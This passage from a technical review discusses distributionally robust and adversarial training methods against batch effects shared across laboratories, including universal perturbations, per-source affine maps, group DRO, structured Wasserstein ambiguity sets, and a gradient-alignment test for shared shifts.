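They suggest this is because an attacker who knows the image can weaken what is already there, such as the edge of a windowsill, while a universal perturbation has to work on images it was not built for, so it can only add new patterns. Training on shared displacements mostly teaches a network to ignore added patterns. A batch effect is also an addition that does not depend on the sample, so this specialisation suits the laboratory case.

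### How the results have moved

These figures are out of date, because training with separate perturbations now reduces accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images much less. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) mixes unaltered images with perturbations of several sizes during training. A wide residual network trained this way reaches 94.2% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 87.3% for the comparable 2018 network, and 48.3% under perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. It is also slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the 2018 network trained with a shared perturbation, so the argument that sharing preserves accuracy is now weaker for this data set.

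The trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains. Giving more weight to unaltered images in the same experiment raised accuracy on them to 94.6% but lowered robustness to 46.6%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle and cites a common explanation that some features predict the class well but change under small perturbations, so a robust network has to do without them.

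*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025), the most direct recent work on universal perturbations, trains the network on images that are each perturbed separately, with no shared displacement. Sun, Sun and Zhao observed that a universal perturbation makes activity in a network's late layers unusually concentrated on a few neurons. They measure this by entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate. Their method perturbs each image to lower the entropy, then trains the network to classify the result correctly. It needs at most 5% of the original training data.

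Over seven networks, the share of images that a universal perturbation pushed into the attacker's chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, at a cost of about two points of ordinary accuracy. The next table gives averages in per cent over the six networks on which they compared methods:

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbations | 29.5 | 45.5 | −16.8 |
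| Ten ready-made universal perturbations | 47.6 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 2.2 | −11.0 |
| Democratic Training | 66.5 | 2.6 | −2.2 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability near the decision boundary. It was the most accurate under attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by eleven points. The fixed set of ten perturbations did poorly even though it came from the right kind of attack, probably because a network can learn to ignore ten specific patterns. The adversary has to keep finding new ones as the network changes.

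Sun and colleagues measured success rates for four further kinds of attack using perturbations trained for the original networks, which they applied before and after the repair. Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues used a harder test, in which they searched for new perturbations against the defended network. The low entropy is also a symptom of an engineered attack, so we shouldn't expect a change of reagent to cause it.

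Research on adversarial training for vision-language models, which match images with text, has concentrated on separate perturbations for each example and on preserving the model's general abilities. Early defences briefly fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that this greatly reduced performance on unaltered images, and instead trained on perturbed images from the start of pre-training. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes methods that update less of the model by learning only a robust text prompt, but *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports that such methods often perform poorly on classes absent from training.

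The perturbations are also small. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), the adversary takes two steps and changes each pixel by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 8 or 10 in the universal attacks of 2018. Robustness to such small changes is little evidence of robustness to a shared pattern ten times as large.

### One affine map for each data source

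A single displacement cannot reproduce shifts and changes of scale that differ between laboratories. In the federated-learning method described above, Reisizadeh and colleagues allow both by giving each source k its own map Λ_k x + δ_k. They also state the problem with caps on the map instead of a penalty:

‖Λ_k − I‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖δ_k‖ ≤ ε₂

where the first norm is the root of the summed squared entries. Setting Λ_k = I and using one δ for all sources gives back the universal perturbation.

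The cap on Λ_k has a useful consequence. For two samples x and x′ from the same source,

‖Λ_k(x − x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖(Λ_k − I)(x − x′)‖ ≥ (1 − ε₁)‖x − x′‖

With ε₁ = 0.2, two samples from the same laboratory keep at least 80% of their original distance. The adversary therefore cannot merge the classes within one laboratory, as it could in the two-point example by sending both samples to 0. It also cannot swap the two tumour types in the single-gene example, because that would require a negative slope. It can still move type A samples from one laboratory onto the readings of type B samples from another, because each laboratory has its own map.

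An affine map cannot reproduce the effect of a detector that saturates at high readings, or a distortion that affects only some samples from a laboratory. A diagonal Λ_k also rules out mixing between genes. But with four laboratories and 1,000 genes, the adversary chooses only 8,000 numbers, compared with 400,000 if it displaced each of the 400 samples separately.

The right caps depend on whether the modeller centres each gene's readings, because the matrix stretches readings about zero. If a gene's readings average 5 and a new machine stretches them by 10% around that average, the map needs a slope of 1.1 and a shift of −0.5, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.25. If the modeller first subtracts the average, the same distortion needs no shift and the penalty is 0.01. The caps also have to allow for distortions in the training laboratories. If no laboratory's shift is longer than r, the difference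 between a training laboratory's shift and a new laboratory's can still be as long as 2r, so ε₂ has to cover 2r.

Reisizadeh and colleagues solve the inner problem with an algorithm called FedRobust. In every round, each device takes one ascent step on its own map and one descent step on its copy of the model. After a set number of rounds, a server averages the copies and sends the result back. The maps stay on the devices and carry over from round to round, so the devices don't have to complete an inner loop. The convergence proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient guarantees that the objective is close to its optimum, but deep networks may not satisfy this condition.

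In their image experiments, a simple linear filter on the test images considerably degraded a model from standard federated training, and training against the affine adversary clearly outperformed both standard and adversarial training. These tests used affine distortions, the kind the method trains for, so the cell-screening results of Tong and colleagues are better evidence for real batches.

### When a learned map ties nothing together

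A neural network could represent more complicated distortions than an affine map. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, write the adversary's problem as a search for one transport map T, but T may be any function with finite mean square. As they note, the problem therefore splits into a separate search at every point, so it does not impose the restriction wanted here.

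Their algorithm keeps a moved copy v_i of each training sample x_i and, in each step, moves v_i up the gradient of the loss minus the transport penalty. The classifier then takes a descent step on the moved copies. A network also learns to predict v_i from x_i by least squares. All samples share this one map, but the classifier never trains on its output. The network is there to produce worst cases for new samples without another search.

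In a small regression problem, the single loop needed 751 evaluations of the adversary's gradient, compared with 1,078 for a method that solves every search fully. The convergence theorem covers both weak and strong penalties, but for weak penalties it assumes that each search has a single maximum and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

Under a strong penalty, similar samples tend to move similarly even when the adversary is not restricted to one perturbation or map. If L is the smoothness constant of the loss and λ = L, twice the threshold L/2, a bound of Cheng and colleagues implies that two samples of the same class end up at most twice as far apart as they began. The adversary's map is therefore continuous within each class, but samples far apart may still move in opposite directions, so they need not share a common shift.

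In their image experiments, the map also depends on the class. That would be a mistake for a batch effect, even with a very restricted F. If F contained only shifts but allowed a different one for each class, the adversary in the two-point example could move the +1 sample down and the −1 sample up, making every prediction wrong. A map meant to imitate an instrument should not take the label as input, because the instrument has no access to it.

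A learned map restricts the adversary only if the classifier trains on the map's own output and the map is limited in what it can represent. The convex-potential maps described earlier meet the first condition, but they are flexible enough to move each sample largely independently of the others.

### Physical structure without sharing

Knowledge of the measuring process can also restrict the adversary. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study models that recover a signal from indirect measurements, such as a cross-section of an object from X-ray projections. The adversary may change the measurement but not the underlying signal, because the uncertainty lies in the scanner and its noise.

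Letting the adversary change only the measurement makes the worst case milder. Let R be the mean squared reconstruction error on the training data, and let K be an upper limit on how much the reconstruction magnifies a change in the measurement. If the adversary has a budget of ρ, the bound on the root-mean-square error is √R + K√ρ, compared with √R + √(ρ(1 + K²)) when the adversary may change the signal too. When R = 0, the restricted bound is 27.6% lower for K = 1.05 but only 0.5% lower for K = 10, so the restriction has little effect when the reconstruction strongly magnifies noise.

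But the adversary can still perturb each sample independently, because the dual formula again contains a separate maximum for each sample, now over measurements alone. Even if the modeller allows only a list of physically plausible scanners, the definition lets the adversary use a different scanner for every image. If the adversary had to use the same scanner throughout, it would choose the one with the highest average loss over all images, which is the first formula of this section with F as the list. For a short list, the inner maximisation can be done by computing each scanner's average loss and comparing them.

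In practice, a smoother calculation replaces the search for a single worst measurement. It draws a few noisy versions of each measurement and gives far more weight to those with a high loss, while an outer search adjusts λ.

One of their tests does involve a shared change. They trained a robust network to sharpen blurred digits, then tested it on blurs it had not seen in training, including motion blur, with each blur applied to all images alike. The robust network had lower errors than one with the same architecture trained on noisy images. Per-sample training can therefore help against shared changes, as the ordering of risks suggests. The test did not include a network trained against shared changes of blur, so it does not show how much better such a network would have done.

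### Choosing between a hard restriction and a soft group cost

A soft cost such as C_κ allows individual movement at a surcharge, and the surcharge may be less of a deterrent than it looks. Treat the whole training set as one group and approximate the loss by straight lines, with ḡ and v as before. With a budget of ρ, the adversary can raise the average loss by

√ρ √(‖ḡ‖² + v/(1 + κ))

This is the formula for heaps with 1 + κ in place of s. In this approximation, κ = 63 leaves the adversary as strong as one shared shift per heap of 64. If ‖ḡ‖ is a tenth of the typical gradient length, the adversary keeps 33% of the per-sample gain at κ = 9, compared with 10% for a single common shift. Most of the harm still comes from individual movement, despite the penalty, because there are many more ways to move individually than together. Reducing the total gain to within a tenth of the common-shift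 value takes a κ of about 470.

So a hard restriction works better when individual gradients mostly point in unrelated directions, which is likely with thousands of genes, and when the classes are close together relative to the expected shift. It is also easier to set up, because its caps are in the same units as the measurements and the adversary searches over few enough numbers to carry them over from one minibatch to the next.

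The drawback is that the model is not protected against shifts outside F. The harm depends less on the size of the part F misses than on how that part relates to the labels. When a new laboratory adds a common shift plus unrelated errors in each sample, the effects of those errors on the loss largely cancel in the average. The effects add up, however, if the residuals after the best common shift are positive for type A and negative for type B. Laboratories that have measured the same reference samples can check for this by fitting a shift or an affine map from one laboratory to the other and comparing the residuals between classes. A clear difference is a reason to use a larger F or a soft cost.

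Published results do not decide the matter, because the tests of shared perturbations and of group costs used different networks and attacks.

The two approaches are also easy to combine. The adversary can choose one shift b for the group, with ‖b‖ ≤ ε, and then an extra displacement for each sample, with a much tighter cap. In the two-point example, a shared shift of up to 1.1 and individual displacements of up to 0.1 cannot raise the error of the threshold at 0 above 50%, because making both predictions wrong requires an individual displacement of at least 1.

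## Restricting which joint distributions the ambiguity set contains

Another way to keep implausible data out of training is to leave the transport cost additive but let the adversary choose only distributions in the ball that meet an extra condition. The condition can concern how different samples relate to each other or how the features of one sample relate. A batch effect is a relation between samples, so a condition on features helps only if the modeller can adapt it to apply across samples.

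### Independent samples from one unknown distribution

Kharitenko and colleagues study groups of N samples drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Their ambiguity set is

{ P^N : W_c(P, P̂) ≤ ρ }

where P^N is the joint distribution of N independent draws from P. The condition concerns different samples and leaves the features within a sample free.

This set is not convex. Suppose one distribution puts every reading at 1 and another puts every reading at −1. Two draws are always (1, 1) under the first and (−1, −1) under the second. In an equal mixture of these two cases, either reading determines the other, so the draws are not independent and the mixture lies outside the set. The duality theorem for the ordinary ball relied on such mixtures, so it does not apply here.

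The missing mixture represents a random batch effect, in which one coin toss shifts all of a laboratory's samples together. Leaving it out does not weaken the bound, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under its components and cannot exceed the highest of them. A bound that holds for every fixed laboratory whose distribution is in the ball therefore also holds for a laboratory drawn at random from among them.

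Two examples, both with two samples and squared distance, show how much the restriction can matter. In the first, P̂ has all its mass at 0 and the loss is ½(x_1 − x_2)². Under independent draws from P, the expected loss is the variance of P, which the budget limits to ρ. The adversary reaches this limit by putting half the mass at √ρ and half at −√ρ. The result is half the earlier worst case of 2ρ for the ordinary ball over pairs, because independent draws land on opposite sides only half the time.

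In the other example, P̂ has half its mass at 1 and half at −1, and the loss is −x_1x_2. Under independent draws, the expected loss is minus the square of the mean of P. This is never positive, and P̂ already has a mean of zero, so the worst case is 0 for every radius. The ordinary bound is at least ρ, and at ρ = 1 it is 2.60. The adversary reaches this value by moving samples in opposite-sign pairs out to ±2.37 and samples in equal-sign pairs in to ±0.63, so each sample's movement depends on the other sample in its pair.

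### Reordering the samples and adding copies

The restricted problem is not convex, so Kharitenko and colleagues derive a series of upper bounds for it. They use the fact that independent draws from one distribution have the same joint distribution in any order. Replacing the loss with its average over all orderings therefore does not change the restricted worst case. The worst case of the averaged loss over the ordinary ball is still a valid upper bound, and it is never higher than the bound for the original loss.

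For example, suppose the points are again ±1, the loss is −2x_1² − 2x_1x_2, and ρ = 0.25. The restricted worst case is −0.50, and the ordinary bound is 0.40. Averaging the loss over the two orderings gives −(x_1 + x_2)², which lowers the bound to −0.17 and closes almost two thirds of the gap.

A loss that already treats the samples alike, such as −x_1x_2, gains nothing from this step. The remedy is to add copies. Draw M samples instead of two, apply the loss to the first two, and average over all orderings of the M samples. The loss becomes minus the average product over all pairs. This equals

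[Σ_i x_i² − (Σ_i x_i)²] / (M(M − 1))

and so is at most the mean square of the samples divided by M − 1. The samples start with a root mean square of 1 and the budget lets the adversary move them by a root mean square of √ρ, so the bound is at most

(√ρ + 1)² / (M − 1)

At ρ = 1, this is 0.08 for 50 samples and 0.01 for 401. Among many samples, most pairs cannot have opposite signs, even though two samples alone can.

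The bounds never rise as M grows, but they do not always reach the restricted worst case. In the limit, they allow a random laboratory whose distance from P̂ is at most ρ on average, whereas the original set requires every laboratory to be within ρ of P̂. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that the two worst cases are equal if the loss is concave and the transport cost is convex. For the loss x_1x_2², with all of P̂'s mass at 0, the gap is infinite. The restricted worst case is ρ^1.5, but a random laboratory lets the adversary move all the samples to t with probability ρ/t². The expected loss is then ρt, which grows without limit as t increases.

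They leave open whether a gap can occur when the ordinary bound is finite. An example with a bounded loss shows that it can. Suppose the nominal distribution has all its mass at 0, ρ = 0.1, and the loss is 1 if both samples are at least 1 and 0 otherwise. If the samples are drawn independently from one distribution within this budget, both reach 1 with probability at most 0.01, so the expected loss is at most 0.01. If instead one laboratory in ten shifts all its readings to 1, the average transport cost per sample is still 0.1 for any number of copies, but the expected loss is 0.1.

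Computation limits the method to small problems. For concave losses built from linear pieces, each bound is the solution of a convex program that needs variables for every unordered selection of M training points. With 400 distinct samples and M = 3, there are 10.7 million selections. Neural network losses are also rarely concave in the features, so the convergence proof does not cover them.

### Losses that average over samples

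For an ordinary classifier, requiring independence changes nothing at all. The loss of a group is the average of its samples' losses, and each sample follows P, so

E[(1/N) Σ_i ℓ(x_i)] = E_P[ℓ(x)]

The worst-case value over P equals that over the ordinary ball for single samples. The unrestricted ball over groups gives the same value, as shown earlier, so the restriction does not change the worst case.

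In the two-point example, the adversary can choose a distribution that puts the +1 sample at −0.1 and the −1 sample at 0.1. Every sample drawn independently from it is misclassified. The movement is implausible because each sample's displacement depends on its own label, and this can happen even when the samples are completely independent of each other.

Independence can matter when the loss depends on the samples jointly. This happens when a network recomputes its internal means from a new laboratory's batch, as in the cell-screening experiments, because each prediction then depends on the other samples. It also happens when the loss counts the laboratories where more than a tenth of the predictions are wrong.

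### Separate balls for separate components

In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) assume that the components of a single random vector are independent, such as the disturbances acting on different robots. They put a separate Wasserstein ball around the observed distribution of each component. Their ambiguity set, which they call a Wasserstein hyperrectangle, contains every product of one distribution from each ball.

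Restricting the joint distributions is meant to reduce the amount of data needed. The usual bound on the radius of a ball that contains the true distribution with a given confidence falls as slowly in high dimensions as Kim and Kwon's bound on excess risk, so with ten features, halving it also takes 1,024 times as much data. If the ten features are independent and the transport cost is plain distance, each feature can have its own one-dimensional ball, and four times as much data is enough to halve the bound on each radius. The confidence levels multiply, so if each of the ten balls contains its feature's true distribution with 99.5% confidence, they all do with about 95% confidence.

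Gene expression violates the independence assumption because genes regulate one another. A classifier would also have to treat the label and features jointly, since it cannot predict a label from features that are independent of it.

One can apply the construction to samples by treating each sample in a group as a component. The samples are then independent, but each may have its own distribution. The next table compares the worst cases in the two examples above at ρ = 1, with N = 2:

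| Allowed distributions | Loss ½(x_1 − x_2)², mass at 0 | Loss −x_1x_2, mass at ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one shared distribution | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, a separate distribution for each sample | 2 | 1 |
| Any dependence, a separate budget for each sample | 2 | 2.60 |
| Any dependence, one total budget | 2 | 2.60 |

Giving each sample its own distribution lets the adversary shift one up and the other down, so this version is unsuitable for batch effects. The third row is a convex relaxation that Chaouach and colleagues call a multi-transport hyperrectangle. It limits the transport cost of each component separately and allows any dependence between components. Its dual has one multiplier per component and applies to far more losses than the product set's dual, which requires the loss to be a sum or a product over components. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that, for identical components,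 the hyperrectangle's bound is never better than their own bound with reordered samples.

Separate budgets for each feature are still useful. A single budget of 640, enough to shift each of 1,000 genes by 0.8, also lets the adversary move one gene by 25 in every sample. With a budget of 0.64 per gene, the root-mean-square movement in each gene is at most 0.8. The set still contains the shared shift, but it also contains opposed shifts of the same size.

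### Moments and ranks

Gao and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Dependence Structure*, restrict the dependence between the coordinates of one sample, such as the returns on different shares. One of their sets combines a Wasserstein ball with a limit on second moments:

E_Q[(X − m_0)(X − m_0)ᵀ] ≤ Σ_0

Here m_0 is a fixed centre, and the fixed matrix Σ_0 bounds the average squared distance from m_0 along every direction. The dual formula has an additional matrix multiplier Λ, which adds the penalty (x − m_0)ᵀΛ(x − m_0) to each sample's search but keeps the searches separate. In their portfolio experiments, the combined set did better than the ball alone or the moment limits alone at low, medium and high correlations.

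For batch effects, this condition can be worse than none. In the two-point example, the mean is 0 and the second moment is 1. Suppose the modeller caps the second moment at 1.5. Shifting both points by 1.1 in the same direction raises it to 2.21, so the set excludes this shift. Moving each point 1.1 towards the other lowers it to 0.01, so the set still includes the movement that makes every prediction wrong.

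The idea carries over if the modeller limits the displacements of a group instead of the positions of single samples. For one gene, let Δ list the displacements of m samples, and require

E[ΔΔᵀ] ≤ τ²J + σ²I

where J is the matrix of ones and I the identity. With τ² = 1.21 and σ² = 0.01, the set contains a shared shift of 1.1. It excludes the opposed movement in random groups with equal chances of either label, because there the displacements of different samples are uncorrelated and their second-moment matrix is 1.21I. Since the order of the samples does not matter, the multiplier can take a form with one charge for the mean displacement and another for differences from it. This is the group cost C_κ again, with the optimisation choosing κ.

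Gao and Kleywegt's other condition concerns the copula, which is the joint distribution of the coordinates' ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The copula records how the coordinates depend on one another, but not their individual distributions. *Embedding Dependencies Between Wind Farms in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (Arrigo, Kazempour and colleagues, 2021) uses such a condition for planning electricity supply. Neighbouring wind farms tend to be windy together, but an ordinary ball also contains distributions with a completely different pattern. The paper therefore sets one radius for the distribution and another for its copula. A copula can represent any kind of dependence, whereas a covariance matrix represents only linear dependence.

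Neither paper treats class labels, but the exact condition would suit the tumour classifier well if the label were one coordinate. A shift or positive stretch that applies to all readings of a gene leaves their order unchanged, so the copula stays the same. In the two-point example, both predictions are wrong only if the +1 sample falls below the −1 sample, which reverses their ranks. If the order has to stay the same, the error of the threshold at 0 cannot exceed 50%.

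The tractable versions lose much of this advantage. Arrigo and colleagues calculate the ranks of the new points from the old data, because letting the distribution functions vary makes the problem too hard. They consider this acceptable when the radius is small, but batch effects can be large. If readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a new laboratory adds 0.5 to all of them, their order is unchanged, but their average rank in the old data rises by 0.375. The approximate condition would therefore treat the shift as a substantial change in dependence.

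### Preserving causal equations

*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* also restricts the joint distribution of features within one sample. It assumes that each feature is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Earlier methods preserved only the causal order of the features or only the graph of which feature affects which. A set that preserves only the graph can include distributions in which a very weak effect has become strong. The 2025 method keeps the functions fixed and lets the adversary change the distribution of the noise. If gene 2 equals twice gene 1 plus noise, raising the noise in gene 1 by 1 raises gene 1 by 1 and gene 2 by 2.

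This makes sense for biological change, but a measurement error does not spread along the same paths. If a detector reads gene 1 too high, that does not change the reading of gene 2. The relevant equation for a batch effect is x_i = s_i + b_k, and using it would require treating all the samples from a laboratory as a single causal system with b_k as a common cause. If the transport cost applies to the causes, the cost of changing b_k does not depend on how many samples it moves. With 100 samples, a shared shift then has a hundredth of the total cost of moving each s_i by the same distance.

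The method needs to recover the causes from the observations, but the readings alone are not enough to separate b_k from the neutral profiles s_i. Reference samples measured in every laboratory could make this possible.

### Mixtures of known groups

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, restricts the set much more tightly. It allows only mixtures of the distributions of known groups:

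minimise over θ: max over weights w of Σ_k w_k L_k(θ)

Here L_k is the average loss in group k, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The objective is linear in the weights, so the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out. In that paper, a group is a set of patients who had the same combination of medical tests, and the proportions of the groups may change as clinical practice changes. If four laboratories have error rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 60%, ordinary training on equal numbers of samples from each minimises the average error rate, initially 27.5%, while group DRO minimises the highest, initially 60%.

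The adversary must now treat all samples in a group alike. It can choose only three numbers freely for four laboratories, and it cannot move type A one way and type B the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that for groups of equal size the same problem arises from a Gromov–Wasserstein ball of radius 0. The construction starts with n points that are all at distance 1 from one another, and sets the distances between training samples so that n samples are all at distance 1 from one another exactly when they form a group. A radius of 0 requires every distance to stay the same, so the n points can map only onto a whole group.

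Group DRO cannot produce a shift that no known group has, so it helps with a new group only to the extent that the new data resemble a mixture of data from the known groups. Suppose the samples in the two-point example come from four laboratories that shift their readings by −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The threshold at 0 makes no errors on any of them, so the adversary cannot raise the threshold's loss above zero by reweighting the laboratories. If a fifth laboratory shifts its readings by 1.1, half the predictions for it are wrong.

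The results for known groups are mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO noticeably improved average accuracy across groups on most data sets. On one of them, ordinary training misclassified nearly all the minority samples. Group DRO corrected about half of these errors but did somewhat worse on the majority groups. The study also warns that a handful of minority samples may not represent their group. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which studies models that assign codes and sub-codes to text, standard reweighting lowered the average group loss, but it also lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A steadier reweighting rule raised both F1 scores by 1.1 points.

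Another weakness of group DRO is that the group with the highest loss may not be the one most like future data. A laboratory may have a high loss because it sees difficult cases or sends poor samples, and group DRO still concentrates on it.

### A ball around each group

One can put a Wasserstein ball around each group and let the adversary mix distributions from the balls, which allows new data points as well as new group proportions. Qian, Hu and Li (2019) combined the two ideas early on in *Hierarchically Robust Representation Learning*. Their adversary reweights broad concepts in an image collection, such as dogs, and also perturbs individual images. To save time, they replace the search for each perturbation with an upper bound. They compute the bound from an image altered along the gradient and add a penalty on the size of the network's weights.

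*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* gives each group its own radius, to allow for sampling error and for shifts within groups. *TPO* (2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, also limits how far the group weights can move. With equal weights on four groups and a limit of 0.1, the adversary can raise one weight from 0.25 to 0.35. In the example with four error rates, this gives a worst case of 32.5%, which is between the average error rate and that of the worst group.

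Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, show how the problem separates when each group is a client in federated learning:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = max over w of Σ_k w_k max over Q_k in ball k of E_{Q_k}[ℓ]

The separation holds because each Q_k affects only its own term. Each ball still uses the ordinary per-sample transport cost, which has the same weakness as before.

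The separate balls do shorten the distance to a new laboratory. Suppose that four laboratories measure the same reference sample and read −3, −1, 1 and 3, while a fifth reads 4. The average squared distance from the pooled data to 4 is 21. The squared distance from the fourth laboratory's data is only 1, so a radius of 1 around each laboratory is enough to reach the fifth.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss from above if each radius is large enough to cover sampling error. The proof assumes that the new data are a mixture of the true client distributions, so it applies to a new mix of the same laboratories but not to a fifth laboratory. Radii that cover only sampling error shrink as data accumulate, and the method approaches plain group DRO.

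They tested the method on simulated demand in six markets. The best-represented market supplied 600 training samples and the least-represented only 25, but the latter made up 60% of the test mixture. Each market except the largest also received its own small shift in price, advertising and maturity, common to all its test samples apart from clipping at the ends of the scale. The table shows the mean squared error over ten repetitions when all clients took part in every round:

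| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weights from the training data | 0.0352 ± 0.0023 |
| Worst-case weights | 0.0148 ± 0.0025 |
| Worst-case weights, same penalty in every market | 0.0142 ± 0.0023 |
| Worst-case weights, separate penalties | 0.0136 ± 0.0022 |

Reweighting the markets removed 58% of the error, and adding the balls with separate penalties removed 8% of the remaining error, a gain of about half a standard deviation. Each repetition used the same data for every method, so the differences between methods may vary less than the error bars indicate, but the paper does not report the spread of those differences. The method with separate penalties also had the lowest error when there was no shift within markets, so part of its advantage probably comes from guarding against small samples. Ordinary weights did best when the test mixture matched the training mixture.

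The separation formula does not require the local sets to be Wasserstein balls. A modeller who expects additive batch effects can replace each ball by the shared shifts of that laboratory's data:

minimise over θ: max over k and ‖b‖ ≤ ε of the average of ℓ(θ; x_i + b, y_i) over the samples of laboratory k

This removes the opposed movements and keeps the shorter distance. In the example with readings of −3, −1, 1 and 3, an ε of 1 is large enough to include the fifth laboratory. As with a group cost, the two classes need equal total weight within each laboratory.

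## Testing a model against shifts shared by a group

Before choosing among these methods, one can check whether a shared adversary and a per-sample adversary would behave differently on the model. This check takes a single pass through the data, while the later tests require attacks, data from other laboratories and repeated training.

### The gradient-alignment ratio

As before, let g_i be the gradient of the loss at sample i, and ḡ the mean of m such gradients. For small displacements under squared distance with penalty λ, the per-sample adversary approximately maximises

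(1/m) Σ_i (g_i·δ_i − λ‖δ_i‖²)

The best displacement is g_i/(2λ), and the objective rises by the mean of ‖g_i‖² divided by 4λ. If all samples have to share one δ, the objective is ḡ·δ − λ‖δ‖². The best choice is then ḡ/(2λ), and the gain is ‖ḡ‖²/(4λ). The shared adversary's gain as a fraction of the per-sample adversary's is therefore

A = ‖ḡ‖² / ((1/m) Σ_i ‖g_i‖²)

For the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3), the mean is (2, 2) and A is 8/10, or 0.8. For m gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, A is about 1/m. The ratio given earlier for a fixed radius is the square root of A. The two ratios differ because, under a fixed penalty, the shared adversary also moves the samples a shorter distance.

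If A is close to 1, ordinary adversarial training already uses nearly the right shifts. If A is low, the choice of method matters, but shared shifts may still do harm. In the two-point example with the loss −yx, A is 0, yet a shared shift of 1.1 makes half the predictions wrong. It also helps to compute A within each class. If A is near 1 within each class but near 0 overall, the per-sample adversary gains by pushing the classes in opposite directions, which no additive batch effect does.

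Small minibatches overstate the alignment A, since even unrelated gradients give A = 1/m in a minibatch of m samples. The corrected value (mA − 1)/(m − 1) is the average inner product of two different gradients, divided by the gradients' mean squared length. If a minibatch of 40 gives A = 0.05, the corrected value is 0.026, so about half of the apparent alignment was due to chance.

The ratio also has to match the limit on the adversary. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same linear approximation to study how one fixed pattern, added to every input, can make a trained network perform a different task. The paper caps the change to each pixel separately, so it measures gradients by the sum of their absolute entries. Its ratio is 1 for the gradients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), although they are at right angles and A is only 0.5. With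 a cap on each pixel, a shared pattern can change the first and third pixels by the full amount and harm each sample as much as a separate attack would. Under squared distance, changing both pixels by that amount counts as twice as large a shift as changing one.

### Attacks at matched budgets

The next step is to attack the trained model twice, once with the expected structure and once with a separate displacement for each sample. The shared shift should be fitted on some samples and scored on others, because it can overfit the samples used to find it. Mummadi and colleagues fitted their CIFAR-10 perturbations on 5,000 images and scored them on 512 others. At that sample size, an error rate of 75% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. For tissue samples, the two sets should come from different patients.

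To compare a shared shift b fairly with separate displacements, we have to match their budgets. Capping each separate displacement at the length of b is too strict, because in a ball of radius ‖b‖² the adversary may also divide its budget unevenly among the samples. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) does this. For classification error, the adversary only needs to know the distance from each sample to the nearest misclassified point. It moves the samples with the shortest distances first and continues until the budget runs out.

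Suppose four samples lie 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from their nearest mistakes, and the average squared distance moved may not exceed 0.25, so the total may not exceed 1. Moving the first two samples to their nearest mistakes uses 0.29 of that total. The remaining 0.71 is enough to move 71% of the third sample's mass, which gives an error rate of 68%. If each sample could move at most 0.5, the error rate would be 50%.

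The difference can be large for real networks. Le and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 84.59% accurate on unaltered images. When the change to every image was capped at 8 on the 0–255 scale, their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 55.54%. With a root-mean-square budget of 8, an existing attack that sends each image to a single point reduced it to 46.71%. Collecting more candidate points from the same attack and dividing the budget optimally among them reduced it to 31.42%, and a better search for nearby misclassified images reduced it to 25.19%. A model may therefore seem to withstand unstructured attacks only because the attack used to test it made poor use of the budget.

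Models should be ranked by error rate under attack, not by cross-entropy. With ten classes, a correct prediction with a probability just above 0.1 has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, while a wrong prediction can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.7. Le and colleagues proved that, at every positive radius, a model with almost 100% worst-case error can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than a model with 0%. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

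### Holding out hospitals

The model also needs a test on real groups that were absent from training. Camelyon17-WILDS, a common benchmark for this, contains about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The classifier has to detect tumours. Three of the hospitals supply the training data.

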